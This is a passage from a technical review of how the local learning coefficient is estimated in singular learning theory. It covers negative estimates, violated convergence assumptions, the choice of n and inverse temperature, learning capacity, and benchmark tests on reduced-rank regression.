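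The estimate can stay positive even when a chain escapes to a lower-loss state. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that compresses several features into two dimensions. It attributes negative estimates at high-loss critical points to chains that drop to a lower-loss state when the step size is badly set. With five features, one critical point has a loss of 0.0667 and an LLC between 4 and 5.5, depending on the variant. Another has a loss of 0.0158 and an LLC of 7. If a chain moved from the first to the second, the estimate would be about 7 − 0.0508nβ. At n = 10,000 that is −48, which is obviously wrong, but at n = 500 it is 2.9, which looks plausible.

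This makes it risky to discard only the negative estimates. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent ResNet18 runs by hand, and say that these were too rare to change the curves. Where such runs are common, other runs with the same fault will remain in the data because their estimates are positive.

### Comparing the remedies

The two-temperature formula needs no reference loss. With exact sampling, it also cannot give a negative estimate, because the average loss never rises as β increases. But the estimate can still be wrong, without a negative value to reveal the error. In a direction with slope g and no curvature, the formula gives +n²β1β2g²/γ, while the ordinary estimator gives −(nβ)²g²/γ. With similar temperatures, these errors are almost equal in size and opposite in sign. If the chains have moved to another minimum, the formula estimates the coefficient there. It therefore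 works well when the checkpoint is at a genuine minimum and the reference loss is unknown, but poorly when the checkpoint is on a slope.

**A fresh data sample.** Estimating on data that played no part in training avoids using the data twice. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* does this for its language models, with a separate set of a million lines of text. But ŵ does not minimize the loss on the new data, so the bias can grow. In a regular, realizable model with n training points and n′ fresh ones, the estimate averages

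(d/2)[1 − β(1 + n′/n)], with β = 1/log n′.

If both samples contain a million points, the estimate is 14% too low, twice the bias from using w0. The bias is worse for a network that has memorized its training data, because the sampler can often find nearby parameters that fit the new data better, and the estimate may well be negative.

If the weights are not yet at a minimum, the most direct remedy is to train further until the gradient is negligible. Lowering the learning rate at the end helps, because a high rate keeps the weights bouncing above the minimum. This approach suits a final model that stopped slightly short of the minimum. It does not suit an early checkpoint, because further training may move the weights so far that the estimate describes a different network. It also does not suit a classifier whose loss keeps falling as its weights grow.

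For checkpoints, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) replaced the training labels with the network's own outputs. The current parameter then has zero squared error, so it is a global minimum, and the estimate cannot be negative if the reference loss is computed with the same labels. Furman and Lau applied this to deep linear networks that passed near a series of saddles as they learned maps of increasing rank. The estimate rose each time the training loss dropped.

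Relabelling changes the loss whose geometry the coefficient measures. In the small network y = abx from the first section, if the true slope is 1, then a = b = 0 is a saddle of the loss with the real labels. The network outputs only zeros there, so after relabelling the excess loss is proportional to a²b², and the coefficient is 1/2. This coefficient describes the function the network currently computes and does not depend on the real labels, so two tasks with the same inputs but different labels would give the same coefficient for the same weights.

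## Checking the assumptions about the data and the model

The convergence theorems assume independent data, a compact parameter set, an analytic log-likelihood, a prior that is positive at the best parameters, and relatively finite variance. A network trained on real data probably violates at least one of these conditions. Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an estimate can still be correct when one is violated. How much a violation affects the estimate depends on how the proof uses that condition.

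### Independent data

The proof treats L_n(w) as an average of n independent terms with the same distribution. The central limit theorem then implies that the gap between L_n and L, multiplied by √n, approaches a Gaussian process. The noise term ξ_n comes from this limit.

In his later review of Bayesian statistics, Watanabe uses a theorem of de Finetti to defend the assumption that data points are drawn independently from the same distribution. A model that multiplies the likelihoods of separate data points already treats their order as irrelevant. De Finetti's theorem says that an infinite sequence whose order is irrelevant behaves like independent draws from some unknown distribution, so anyone who accepts the model must also accept the assumption. This argument is only about consistency, and duplicated images or overlapping passages of text are still not independent.

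If every example appears ten times, n data points carry only as much information as n/10 distinct ones, and the noise term in the tempered posterior grows from √(βs) ξ_n to √(10βs) ξ_n. With n = 50,000 and β = 1/log n, √(10β) is 0.96, so tempering barely suppresses the noise.

The data need not all come from the same distribution. Elliott and colleagues study reinforcement learning, where successive versions of an agent generate the data. They use Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem, which allows the distribution to differ from one sample to the next. They still assume that the samples are independent and that the agent's versions converge.

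### A compact parameter set and a positive prior

Watanabe uses the compactness of the parameter set, meaning that it is closed and bounded, to show that only nearly optimal parameters contribute much to the integrals. The proof divides the parameters according to whether the excess loss K(w) is above or below n^(−r), for some r below 1/2. When K(w) is above n^(−r), the total excess training loss nK_n(w) is at least n^(1−r) minus √n times the largest noise in the set. Compactness keeps the largest noise bounded as n grows, so the first term grows faster than the second, and these parameters contribute less than e^(−√n) to the integrals.

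An estimator restricted to a closed ball around w* automatically meets the compactness condition. The Gaussian version does not because it has no sharp cutoff, although its density falls off quickly far from w*.

The prior can change the exponents in the resolved coordinates. For example, if the loss is w² and the prior density is proportional to |w|, the ratio that determines λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 instead of 1/2. Watanabe's theorem still holds, but its λ then depends on both the loss and the prior. Users of the practical estimator needn't check that the prior is positive, because the localizing Gaussian is positive everywhere.

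### Analytic losses and ReLU networks

A function is analytic if its Taylor series reproduces it near every point. The proof needs analyticity to apply Hironaka's theorem. It also needs it to control the noise, by expanding the log-likelihood ratio for each data point in a power series and bounding the coefficients one at a time. Watanabe also requires the ratio to have a finite sixth moment.

The volume law can fail even when the loss has derivatives of every order. For example, the loss e^(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, has them all, but the interval where it is below ε has length 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε as ε goes to zero.

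ReLU units compute max(0, z), which has a corner at zero, so the log-likelihood of a single example is not analytic in the weights. Elliott and colleagues say their theorem covers sigmoid, GELU, swish and polynomial activations, but the network in their experiments uses ReLU and max pooling. The ResNet18 classifiers of Lau and colleagues also use ReLU.

Averaging over inputs removes much of the problem. Suppose a network predicts max(0, x − b) with noise of variance 1, the true b is 0, and x is uniform between −1 and 1. For b between −1 and 1, the excess population loss is

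- b²/4 − b³/6 if b is positive,
- b²/4 − b³/12 if b is negative.

Two analytic pieces meet at the minimum, and λ has its usual value of 1/2. Watanabe's later review defines λ for any piecewise analytic loss, so the coefficient is still defined here. The training loss still has corners, but each comes from a single example and changes the slope by only about 1/n, so the posterior samples average over many of them. This is probably the least worrying of the violations, although no theorem cited here covers it.

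### Relatively finite variance

Let f(x, w) = log p(x|w0) − log p(x|w), which measures how much worse w does than w0 on the data point x. Its mean is the excess loss K(w). The variance is relatively finite if there is a constant c > 0 such that

E[f] ≥ c E[f²]

for every w whose loss is close enough to the minimum.

The proof uses this condition to bound the noise. In the resolved coordinates K is u^(2k), so the mean square of f is at most u^(2k)/c. Because f is a power series, it can be that small only if it contains the factor u^k, which makes the noise shrink like the square root of the excess loss. If the condition fails, the noise can shrink more slowly, and a β of 1/log n may not be enough to suppress it.

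The condition also implies **essential uniqueness**, meaning that all the best parameters define the same distribution. At any other best parameter, E[f] is zero, so E[f²] is also zero, and therefore f is zero for almost every x. Lau and colleagues list essential uniqueness as a separate requirement. Without it, L_n(w0) depends on which best parameter we choose, so the theorem has no single reference loss.

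It is a common mistake to think that the theory requires a realizable distribution. Realizability is merely the easiest way to guarantee relatively finite variance. If p(x|w0) is the true density, the mean of e^(−f) is the integral of p(x|w), which is 1. Therefore

E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1],

and the expression in brackets is close to f²/2 when f is small. So c is about 1/2.

Regular models satisfy the condition even when the distribution is unrealizable. Near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, K grows in proportion to the squared distance from w0, and the mean square of f grows no faster than that.

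| Data distribution | Regular | Singular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realizable | Holds | Holds |
| Unrealizable | Holds | Holds in some cases, fails in others |

A neural network on real data probably falls under the bottom right entry. Watanabe (2010) warns in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that if the condition fails, the training and generalization errors may follow different laws. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. In their deep linear network tests, a target network generated the labels, so the distribution was realizable by construction and the tests cannot show what happens when the condition fails.

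For regression, one can say more about which kind of misfit is dangerous. Suppose the model predicts g(x, w) with Gaussian noise of variance σ², while the real noise has variance v. If the true mean of y is g(x, w0), then near w0

E[f] = E[(g − g0)²]/(2σ²) and E[f²] ≈ v E[(g − g0)²]/σ⁴,

where g0 is short for g(x, w0). So c is about σ²/(2v), and the condition holds although the model has the wrong noise level. The shape of the noise does not matter either, as long as its variance does not depend on x.

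The danger comes from a true function g* that no parameter can produce. The excess loss then has an extra term:

K = (½E[(g − g0)²] + E[(g − g0)(g0 − g*)])/σ².

The second term can be negative and cancel the first, so that changing w changes the predictions but not their average quality. Some of these predictions can then fit the sample better than others by chance, even though they are all equally good on average.

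### A model on a circle

A one-parameter model shows this failure. The data are points in the plane drawn from N(0, I), the standard normal distribution centred on the origin. The model is N((cos w, sin w), I), whose centre lies on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Every point on the circle is equally far from the origin, so every angle w gives the same population loss. The volume V(ε) therefore does not shrink as ε decreases, so λ = 0.

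The training loss does depend on w. Let R be the length of the sample mean and ŵ its direction. Expanding the square in the Gaussian density gives

L_n(w) = constant − R cos(w − ŵ).

R averages about 1.25/√n, and ŵ is equally likely to be any angle. With a uniform prior, the tempered posterior density is proportional to exp(nβR cos(w − ŵ)). At β = 1/log n, the factor nβR grows like √n/log n, so the posterior concentrates around ŵ even though no angle is really better than another. The training loss is almost quadratic near ŵ, so the estimate centred at ŵ tends to 1/2.

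An estimate centred on a fixed angle w lies below that by nβR(1 − cos(w − ŵ)), which grows without bound. The table sets R to its average value and, in the last column, averages over the direction of ŵ.

| n | Estimate centred on ŵ | Average estimate centred on a fixed w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁴ | 0.510 | −13.1 |
| 10⁶ | 0.501 | −90.2 |
| 10⁸ | 0.500 | −680 |

Neither column approaches zero. A sharp cutoff around the fixed angle does not help, because the training loss slopes inside that region too, and the samples concentrate at the end nearest ŵ. Localizing would help if the equally good distributions were in separate valleys, since a small enough ball would then contain only one.

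The free energy also changes form, to nL_n(ŵ) + ¼ log n plus a bounded remainder. WBIC is about nL_n(ŵ) + ½ log n, so it no longer matches the free energy's log n term. If we subtract nL_n(w) at a fixed w from the free energy, instead of nL_n(ŵ), the difference contains a random term of order √n, which is far larger than log n.

A lower β gives the right answer in this example. If β shrinks faster than 1/√n, then nβR goes to zero, the posterior spreads around the whole circle, and both estimates tend to 0. With β = n^(−3/4) and a million data points, the estimate centred on ŵ is about 0.04.

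Some theory exists for failures of this kind. Elliott and colleagues describe a hierarchy of assumptions in Watanabe's work that includes essential uniqueness, relatively finite variance and renormalizability, which Watanabe introduced in 2010. As a starting point for a more general theory, they suggest a 2022 paper by Nagayasu and Watanabe on models whose best distribution is not unique, where the free energy gains a more significant term.

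### When the condition barely holds

An exact circle centred on the truth would be a coincidence, but an approximate one can be almost as bad. If c is small, the noise term in the tempered posterior can be as large as about √(βs/c), and tempering suppresses it only if β is well below c. For a realizable distribution, c is 1/2 and β = 1/log n is usually small enough, but this isn't guaranteed for an unrealizable one.

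If the centre of the data moves from the origin to (0.01, 0), w = 0 is the unique best parameter, the minimum is regular with λ = 1/2, and the variance is relatively finite with c = 0.005. All the conditions then hold. But with a million data points β is 0.072, far above c, and an estimate centred on w = 0 averages about −3.1. Its error would fall below 0.05 only if log n exceeded 1,000. An estimate centred on ŵ is close to 1/2, because the training loss is nearly quadratic around ŵ.

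The condition can also fail when the best distribution is unique. One example replaces the circle with a curve whose distance from the origin at angle w is 1 + w⁴, with the data again centred on the origin and w confined to a small interval around 0. The excess loss is about w⁴, so λ = 1/4, but the mean square of f grows like w². With a million data points, a typical sampling error of 0.001 tilts the training loss to roughly w⁴ − 0.001w. Its minimum is at w = 0.063, and the loss is close to quadratic where the samples fall. The estimate is about 0.54 when centred on ŵ and −2.9 when centred on w = 0.

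In all the examples where the condition fails, the estimate centred on ŵ is too high, because noise adds curvature in a direction that is flat or nearly flat in the population loss. Short chains reduce this error. In the circle model with 50,000 data points, the noise creates a curvature of about 0.006. The ResNet18 chains discussed earlier respond mainly to curvatures above 0.36, so a direction with a curvature of 0.006 would add less than 0.01 to their estimate. But a network may have very many such directions, and nobody seems to have measured their total effect.

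Saving each example's loss during sampling, instead of only the average, allows a rough check of the ratio E[f]/E[f²]. A ratio well above β is reassuring, but the check is uninformative on training data that the network has memorized. Each example's loss at ŵ is then already close to zero and can hardly fall, so nearly every change is positive and the ratio looks reassuring regardless of how the population loss behaves. Held-out data avoid this problem, but ŵ does not minimize the held-out loss, so the slope of that loss at ŵ can distort the ratio.

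### Losses that are not log-likelihoods

One can put any loss into the formula exp(−nβL_n(w)) and sample from the resulting distribution, which statisticians call a Gibbs posterior. The LLC is still well defined, since the volume law only requires the loss to be analytic.

Probability theory fixes the scale of a log-likelihood, which gives β = 1/log n a definite meaning. Other losses have no natural scale. Doubling such a loss leaves λ unchanged but has the same effect on the samples as doubling β, so 1/log n is no more natural a choice of β than 2/log n.

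The argument from realizability also no longer applies, because it relied on probabilities summing to 1, but a condition on signs can replace it. Let f be a sample's loss at w minus its loss at the best parameter, and suppose that 0 ≤ f ≤ M for every sample. Then f² ≤ Mf, so the variance is relatively finite with c = 1/M.

Elliott and colleagues use this approach for reinforcement learning. A sample is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its loss is the best expected return from its starting state minus the return it received. They assume (Assumption 4.1) that this loss is nonnegative for every trajectory that can occur. This holds if the environment responds deterministically to each action and the model contains an optimal policy. The starting state may still be random, since the loss compares each trajectory with the best return from its own starting state.

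Randomness in the environment can violate the assumption. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The best expected return is 1, so a winning gamble has a loss of −1. Let w be the probability of gambling. Every w between 0 and 1 is optimal, and λ = 0, as in the circle model. In a finite sample, the gamble's average return will be slightly above or below 1, which tilts the estimated regret by about 1/√n. The policy with the lowest estimated regret then either always gambles or never gambles, and an estimate of λ centred on that policy tends to 1, the value for a linear loss at the edge of the parameter range. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond deterministic environments will require new techniques.

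Assumption 4.2 is their version of relatively finite variance, applied to each trajectory's reweighted loss. The loss is reweighted because another policy generated the trajectory. In their setting, Assumption 4.1 implies Assumption 4.2 at every global minimum, but not at other local minima.

This matters for their experiments, where an agent searches for cheese on a grid. The estimates of about 28 and 126 come from early stages, when the policy is not yet optimal, so Assumption 4.1 does not settle whether the variance condition holds there. However, their estimator targets the population regret and does not need that condition. Even at the final stage, the theorem does not strictly apply, because the network uses ReLU units and ends in a softmax. The softmax gives every move a positive probability, so no finite weights reach the zero regret that the theorem assumes.

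### Networks trained on an equation

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* takes the opposite approach and turns its loss into a log-likelihood. The residual is the amount by which the network's output violates the heat equation at a given point. The paper treats each point as an observation of a residual of zero, with Gaussian error of standard deviation σ, which produces the factor 1/(2σ²) in its training loss.

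The data cannot determine σ, since every observed residual is exactly zero. The distribution is also unrealizable, because no Gaussian with a positive σ puts all its probability on zero, and because the trained network still had a mean squared residual of 1.85 × 10⁻⁵.

Neither fact rules out relatively finite variance. If some parameter solved the equation exactly, every other parameter would have an equal or higher loss at each point, and the sign condition would hold. A small residual acts like noise of variance v = 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ in the regression formula, as long as it does not cancel the growth of the loss the way the circle does. The formula then gives c ≈ 2.7 at σ = 0.01. The paper used 256 evaluation points, for which 1/log n is 0.18, so such noise probably did not cause its negative estimates at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.003, c falls to about 0.24, which is close to β. The paper reaches nearly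 the same lower limit for σ by requiring the model to assign a reasonable probability to a residual of zero.

The reformulation applies only to networks that satisfy the initial and boundary conditions automatically. The paper builds these conditions in by writing the solution as sin(πx) + tx(x − 1)N(x, t), where N is the network's output. This formula fixes the solution at x = 0 and x = 1, but the domain ends at x = 2. Unless the formula contains a misprint, the experiments did not enforce the boundary condition at x = 2.

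Many networks of this type instead add a penalty for each violated condition, with a weight chosen by the user. If some parameter makes every penalty zero, changing the positive weights doesn't change the LLC, because the new excess loss stays between two positive constant multiples of the old one. The estimate can still change, since each weight sets how strongly one part of the loss affects the samples. If the penalties cannot all be zero at once, the weights also determine where the minimum is, so different weights may lead to different coefficients.

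## Deciding what n stands for

The estimator uses n in three places. It is the number of data points used to compute L_n, it sets the temperature through β = 1/log n, and it appears in the factor nβ that multiplies the rise in loss. With 50,000 labelled images, n is 50,000 in all three places. With a language model, n could count documents, sequences, tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads) or everything the model saw in training, and these counts can differ by factors of thousands.

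### Only the product nβ matters

L_n is an average, so once the data set is large, adding more data barely changes it. Apart from L_n, the localized posterior and the prefactor depend on n and β only through the product nβ. Setting n = 1,000,000 and β = 0.001 therefore gives the same estimate as setting n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, up to noise in L_n, since nβ = 1,000 in both cases.

Elliott and colleagues make this exact with the annealed posterior, a term from statistical mechanics. It replaces the loss measured on data with the population loss, here the regret G, so its density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβG(w)). This formula involves no data set, and n and β matter only through their product. The estimator built on this posterior converges to λ as nβ grows.

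This also describes their sampler, which draws fresh trajectories from the current policy at every step, so there is no fixed data set whose size could be n. They describe n in one place as the number of training steps and in another as the number of trajectories seen so far, which is larger by a factor of the batch size. The discrepancy does not affect their estimates, because they set nβ directly.

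The size of a fixed data set still controls the noise. If the loss is computed on N data points and nβ is set to t, the inverse temperature is t/N, and the noise term from the earlier expansion is proportional to √(t/N). With a million data points, this factor is 0.27 at β = 1/log N but only 0.03 at t = 1,000.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* checked this on small transformers trained to solve linear regression problems. It held the sampler's settings fixed, at values that imply an nβ of about 67, and varied the size of the data set from which the sampler drew its batches. Past a certain size, more data made little difference to the estimates. So N can be as large as is convenient, but t needs a deliberate choice. (A network that has memorized its training data is an exception, because its training loss and population loss differ however small t is.)

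### What counts as one data point

In the theory, n is the number of independent draws from the data distribution. Training on 50,000 images for ten passes still gives n = 50,000. The tokens in a passage of text are not independent, so the theory does not justify counting them separately.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, treat each context as one data point. A context is the block of consecutive tokens that a transformer processes together. The model assigns each token after the first a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the rest of the block given its first token. The negative log-likelihood of one data point is therefore the sum of the losses on its tokens.

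Training code often reports the mean loss per token instead. If the sampler uses that mean and n counts sequences, the loss is too small by a factor of the sequence length. The table shows the effect for a billion tokens split into a million sequences of 1,000 tokens. Its last column gives the average rise in loss that corresponds to an estimate of 100, in nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms).

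| One data point | Its loss | n | β = 1/log n | Factor multiplying the mean loss per token | Rise per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Own loss | 10⁹ | 0.048 | 48.3 million | 0.0000021 |
| Sequence | Sum over 1,000 tokens | 10⁶ | 0.072 | 72.4 million | 0.0000014 |
| Document of ten sequences | Sum over 10,000 tokens | 10⁵ | 0.087 | 86.9 million | 0.0000012 |
| Sequence | Mean over 1,000 tokens | 10⁶ | 0.072 | 72,400 | 0.0014 |

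The first three rows have similar values because regrouping the tokens changes log n but not the total log-likelihood. The last row is lower than the first by a factor of 667, almost entirely because it averages the log-likelihood instead of summing it.

The last row would make sense if the model had to predict only one token per sequence, at a random position. The model's expected loss would then equal the mean loss per token, and each sequence would count once. The study of transformer development compared this version of the loss with the usual one on its regression transformers. The ordering of the checkpoints stayed the same, and the values hardly changed except at the final checkpoint.

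Multiplying nβ by 667 doesn't change the contribution of a quadratic direction that already counts fully, but it divides the curvature threshold γ/(nβ) by 667, so flatter directions start to count. In the earlier example with 11,100 directions of three different curvatures and γ = 1, an exact sampler gives an estimate of 881 at nβ = 72,400 and about 5,450 at nβ = 48.3 million. The larger nβ also makes the estimate much more sensitive to an imperfect minimum. If a nearby point has a loss 0.00001 below the checkpoint's, the estimate falls by 0.7 at the smaller nβ and by 483 at the larger one.

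Elliott and colleagues count all the trajectories seen so far in training when they compare learning with an idealized Bayesian process. Using that count as n to set β = 1/log n in the estimator would make nβ grow from about 8,700 after 100,000 trajectories to 620,000 after ten million. The estimate could then rise through training even if the network stayed the same. Holding nβ at 1,000 for every checkpoint avoids this.

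### The values that transformer studies use

Studies of transformers often use an nβ far below n/log n. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* replaces n with the sampler's batch size m for its language models, so nβ = m/log m, which is 21.7 for m = 100. The body of the paper gives β as 1/log 100, or 0.217, while a table lists an inverse temperature of 0.0000217. Both values give nβ = 21.7 if n is 100 in the body and one million (the number of lines of text set aside for sampling) in the table.

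The study's reason is that a larger nβ requires a smaller step size to keep the sampler stable, and eventually the gradient term overwhelms the added noise. Sampling then requires larger batches and longer chains.

A short calculation shows why tying nβ to the batch size helps. If the gradients of single examples have variance s² in some direction, minibatch sampling adds variance (ηnβ/2)²s²/m at each step, while the deliberate noise adds η. Their ratio is η(nβ)²s²/(4m). Stability limits ηnβ to some constant c that depends on the sharpest direction, so at the largest stable step size the ratio is

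c · (nβ/m) · s²/4.

With nβ = m/log m, the factor nβ/m is 1/log m, or 0.22 for a batch of m = 100. Setting nβ to n/log n instead, with n equal to a million lines, would raise the factor to 724, and minibatch noise could easily dominate the sampling.

The drawback is that nβ then depends on the hardware. The study used batches of 100 because that was the most that fit in memory. With batches of 1,000, the same rule would have given an nβ of 145 for the same network and text.

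Chen and Murfet defend the departure from 1/log n by pointing out that Watanabe's theorem allows β = β0/log n for any fixed β0. But the batch-size rule keeps nβ at 21.7 however much data there is, so β0 shrinks as n grows and the theorem does not apply. With a million lines, β0 is 0.0003. The study itself advises making β as large as the sampler allows, up to 1/log n.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and calls this the "effective sample size". It does not follow the batch-size rule, which would give m/log m = 148 for its batches of 1,024 examples. Its settings were chosen by looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. Such a plateau is evidence that the sampler works at nβ = 30, but not that the estimate would be the same at another nβ.

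### nβ as a resolution

The estimate λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, so the sampled losses are on average λ̂/(nβ) above the reference. It describes the landscape at roughly that height. Features of the loss that matter only much closer to the minimum have little effect on the estimate.

Take the loss w² + 10⁶w⁴, which has its minimum at zero. Very close to zero the quadratic term is larger, so the LLC is 1/2. The two terms are equal at w = 0.001, where the loss is 0.000002, and above that height the loss is mainly quartic. With exact sampling, no noise and a negligible Gaussian term, the estimate is ¼ + ½nβE[w²], which gives:

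| nβ | Average height of the samples | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21.7 | 0.012 | 0.251 |
| 72,400 | 0.0000040 | 0.291 |
| 1 million | 0.00000037 | 0.367 |
| 48.3 million | 0.000000010 | 0.487 |

The estimate here is close to 1/4 if n counts sequences and close to 1/2 if it counts tokens. Only the estimate near 1/2 is close to the LLC, but 1/4 fairly describes the landscape at the losses where the samples lie when n counts sequences.

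The estimate can fall as nβ grows. For example, the loss w⁴/(w² + 10⁻⁶) is quartic near zero and quadratic further out, so its estimate falls from 1/2 towards 1/4.

Suppose a group of weights in a language model encodes a rare pattern in the text, and destroying those weights raises the mean loss per token by at most Δ. The group can then add at most nβΔ to the estimate, however many weights it contains. With Δ = 0.0001, this limit is 0.002 at nβ = 21.7, 7.2 at nβ = 72,400 and about 4,800 at nβ = 48.3 million. At nβ = 21.7, the estimate would be practically the same if the model had never learned the pattern.

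Chen and Murfet develop a theory of this effect. They represent the probabilities of token sequences as tensors (arrays of numbers) and decompose them into patterns called modes. For pairs of adjacent tokens, this decomposition is the singular value decomposition of a matrix, and each mode's singular value is its strength. Under assumptions about how weakly a model's gradients respond to small modes, they prove that the estimate is insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then reflects an "effective" data distribution that lacks the fine detail. They describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial".

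This could explain why estimates are often stable at parameters that do not minimize the population loss. A language model has usually not learned every rare pattern, so its loss still decreases in directions that would learn more of them. If those patterns are below the threshold, the parameter can be close to a minimum for the effective distribution. This is consistent with the earlier formula for slopes, where a slope's effect on the estimate in flat directions is proportional to (nβ)².

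### One temperature or a whole curve

Furman and Lau present 1/log n as the principled choice because it makes the estimator asymptotically unbiased. They use it for data sets from 100 to 100,000 examples, over which nβ rises from 21.7 to about 8,700. A fixed rule prevents researchers from picking the nβ that gives the most attractive result, and it ties the resolution to the amount of data. The 1/log n rule is also the right choice for approximating the free energy for n observations from a single temperature.

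But many other choices of β also recover λ. The match to the free energy comes from a limit in which λ no longer changes with the scale, the best parameters satisfy relatively finite variance, and n is large enough for log n to dominate every constant. A language model at a particular checkpoint may meet none of these conditions. The formula also uses no information about which differences in loss matter for the model.

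One can instead choose the height first. If a stronger model's loss is 0.1 nats per token lower, differences well below 0.1 may be of little interest. For a network with an estimated coefficient around 1,000, this suggests an nβ near 10,000, whatever the size of the training set.

Estimating at many values of nβ avoids the choice. A flat stretch of the curve means that one exponent describes the landscape over a range of heights, and a change in level shows the height at which new structure appears. The area under the curve also has a meaning. Combining the definition of λ̂ with the earlier integral for the free energy gives

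F_n − nL_n(w*) = ∫ λ̂(β) d(log β), with β running from 0 to 1,

where F_n is the free energy with the normalized Gaussian as the prior. If λ̂ varies with β, the curve still gives the free energy, but a single point on it may not.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* includes a sweep over temperatures and describes a trade-off in choosing nβ. A larger nβ keeps the samples more local and reduces bias, but it slows the sampler's movement and so increases the sampling error. Too small an nβ lets the chain cross into another basin. The paper gives the bias as proportional to 1/log(nβ), which is the multiplicity correction and vanishes when the multiplicity m is 1. The example w² + 10⁶w⁴ has m = 1, and its bias at low nβ comes from the quartic term instead.

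Short chains can make a sweep over nβ misleading. For a fixed number of steps, a quadratic direction's contribution to the estimate depends only on the product of the step size η and nβ. If the researcher shrinks η in proportion to 1/(nβ) to keep the sampler stable, this contribution is the same at every nβ. The estimate can then look constant across the sweep, even though flatter directions would contribute at larger nβ if the chain were long enough. A useful sweep therefore needs longer chains at larger nβ.

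### Learning capacity

Physicists have a name for such a curve. In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017), the sample size N takes the role of inverse temperature, and the log-likelihood has no extra factor β. The average energy U(N) is then the expected loss of a Bayesian prediction on a new data point. Heat capacity measures how fast a material's energy rises with temperature, and its counterpart is the learning capacity,

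C(N) = −N² dU/dN.

If U falls as L(w0) + λ/N, then C = λ. Furman and Lau accordingly describe λ as a specific heat at low temperature. In physics, each direction with a quadratic energy contributes ½ to the heat capacity, just as each quadratic direction contributes ½ to the LLC. (LaMont and Wiggins use "learning coefficient" for 2λ.)

For a normal distribution with K unknown means and a normal prior, they find

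C = K / (2(1 + N0/N)²),

where N0 is the number of observations that would be as informative as the prior. The corresponding formula for λ̂ with an exact sampler is K/(2(1 + N0/t)), without the square, where t is nβ and N0 is γ divided by the curvature. At N = N0, a direction contributes ¼ to λ̂ but only ⅛ to C.

λ̂ and C differ because λ̂ uses the energy's value and C uses its slope. Ignoring noise, C equals λ̂ minus the derivative of λ̂ with respect to log t. Imai's variance estimator measures the same quantity as C. λ̂ and C agree wherever the curve of λ̂ against log t is flat, so a gap between λ̂ and the variance estimator at the same nβ is a sign that the estimate depends on the scale.

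Physicists say that a direction freezes out when it stops contributing, and LaMont and Wiggins show that this can happen at small or large N. At small N, the prior determines the parameters and C tends to zero, as in the formula above. At large N, C falls to zero if the parameters must be whole numbers, because once the data single out one value, more data cannot improve the estimate. For a normal distribution with variance 15, this happens when N is well above 15.

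They also computed C numerically for 100 observations from a mixture of two exponential distributions, which has three free parameters. C was 1.5, the regular value, far from the singularity and 0.61 at the singularity.

LaMont and Wiggins considered using β as the inverse temperature, as Watanabe does, but preferred N. Only β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and at other values the average energy is no longer the loss on new data. They acknowledge that β is more convenient for computation because it varies continuously.

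Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured C(N) for real networks without sampling from a posterior. They trained about 100 networks at each of roughly 15 sample sizes, measured the loss on held-out data, fitted a smooth curve and differentiated it.

| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity at the largest N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | MNIST digits, odd or even | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
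| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 images | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| RNN | WikiText-2 | 13.5 million | 5,777 ± 1,151 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 14.0 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

For most of these networks, the curve was level at small and large N and rose in between. Chen and colleagues interpret the upper level as the learning coefficient. The fitted curve was a sigmoid, which always levels off at both ends, but a polynomial fit gave similar estimates. The LSTM's capacity was still rising at the largest N. The theorem that U falls as λ/N is about Bayesian predictions, whereas their networks came from ordinary training. When they used SGLD instead, the capacities were much larger.

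The WikiText-2 figures depend on what N counts. Chen and colleagues give N as two million, presumably tokens, but they describe training on subsets of up to 40,000 rows of text. If the loss stays per token, C is proportional to N, so counting rows instead of tokens would reduce the LSTM's capacity from 14,762 to about 295.

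## Testing the estimator where the answer is known

Measuring an estimator's error requires a model whose coefficient is already known. Apart from the small mixture models discussed earlier, most such models are linear networks. Two-parameter networks were added in 2026.

### Reduced-rank regression

Watanabe tested the two-temperature formula on reduced-rank regression, which predicts y as BAx plus Gaussian noise. The matrix A maps six inputs to H hidden units, and B maps those to six outputs. The true matrix had rank 3, so models with one or two hidden units cannot reproduce it, and models with four or more have more than they need. For each H, Watanabe drew 100 data sets of 500 points and took 2,000 samples per data set at β = 1/log n, then reweighted these samples to get the average at β = 1.5/log n.

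| Hidden units | Half the number of weights | λ | m | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Expected from sampling alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

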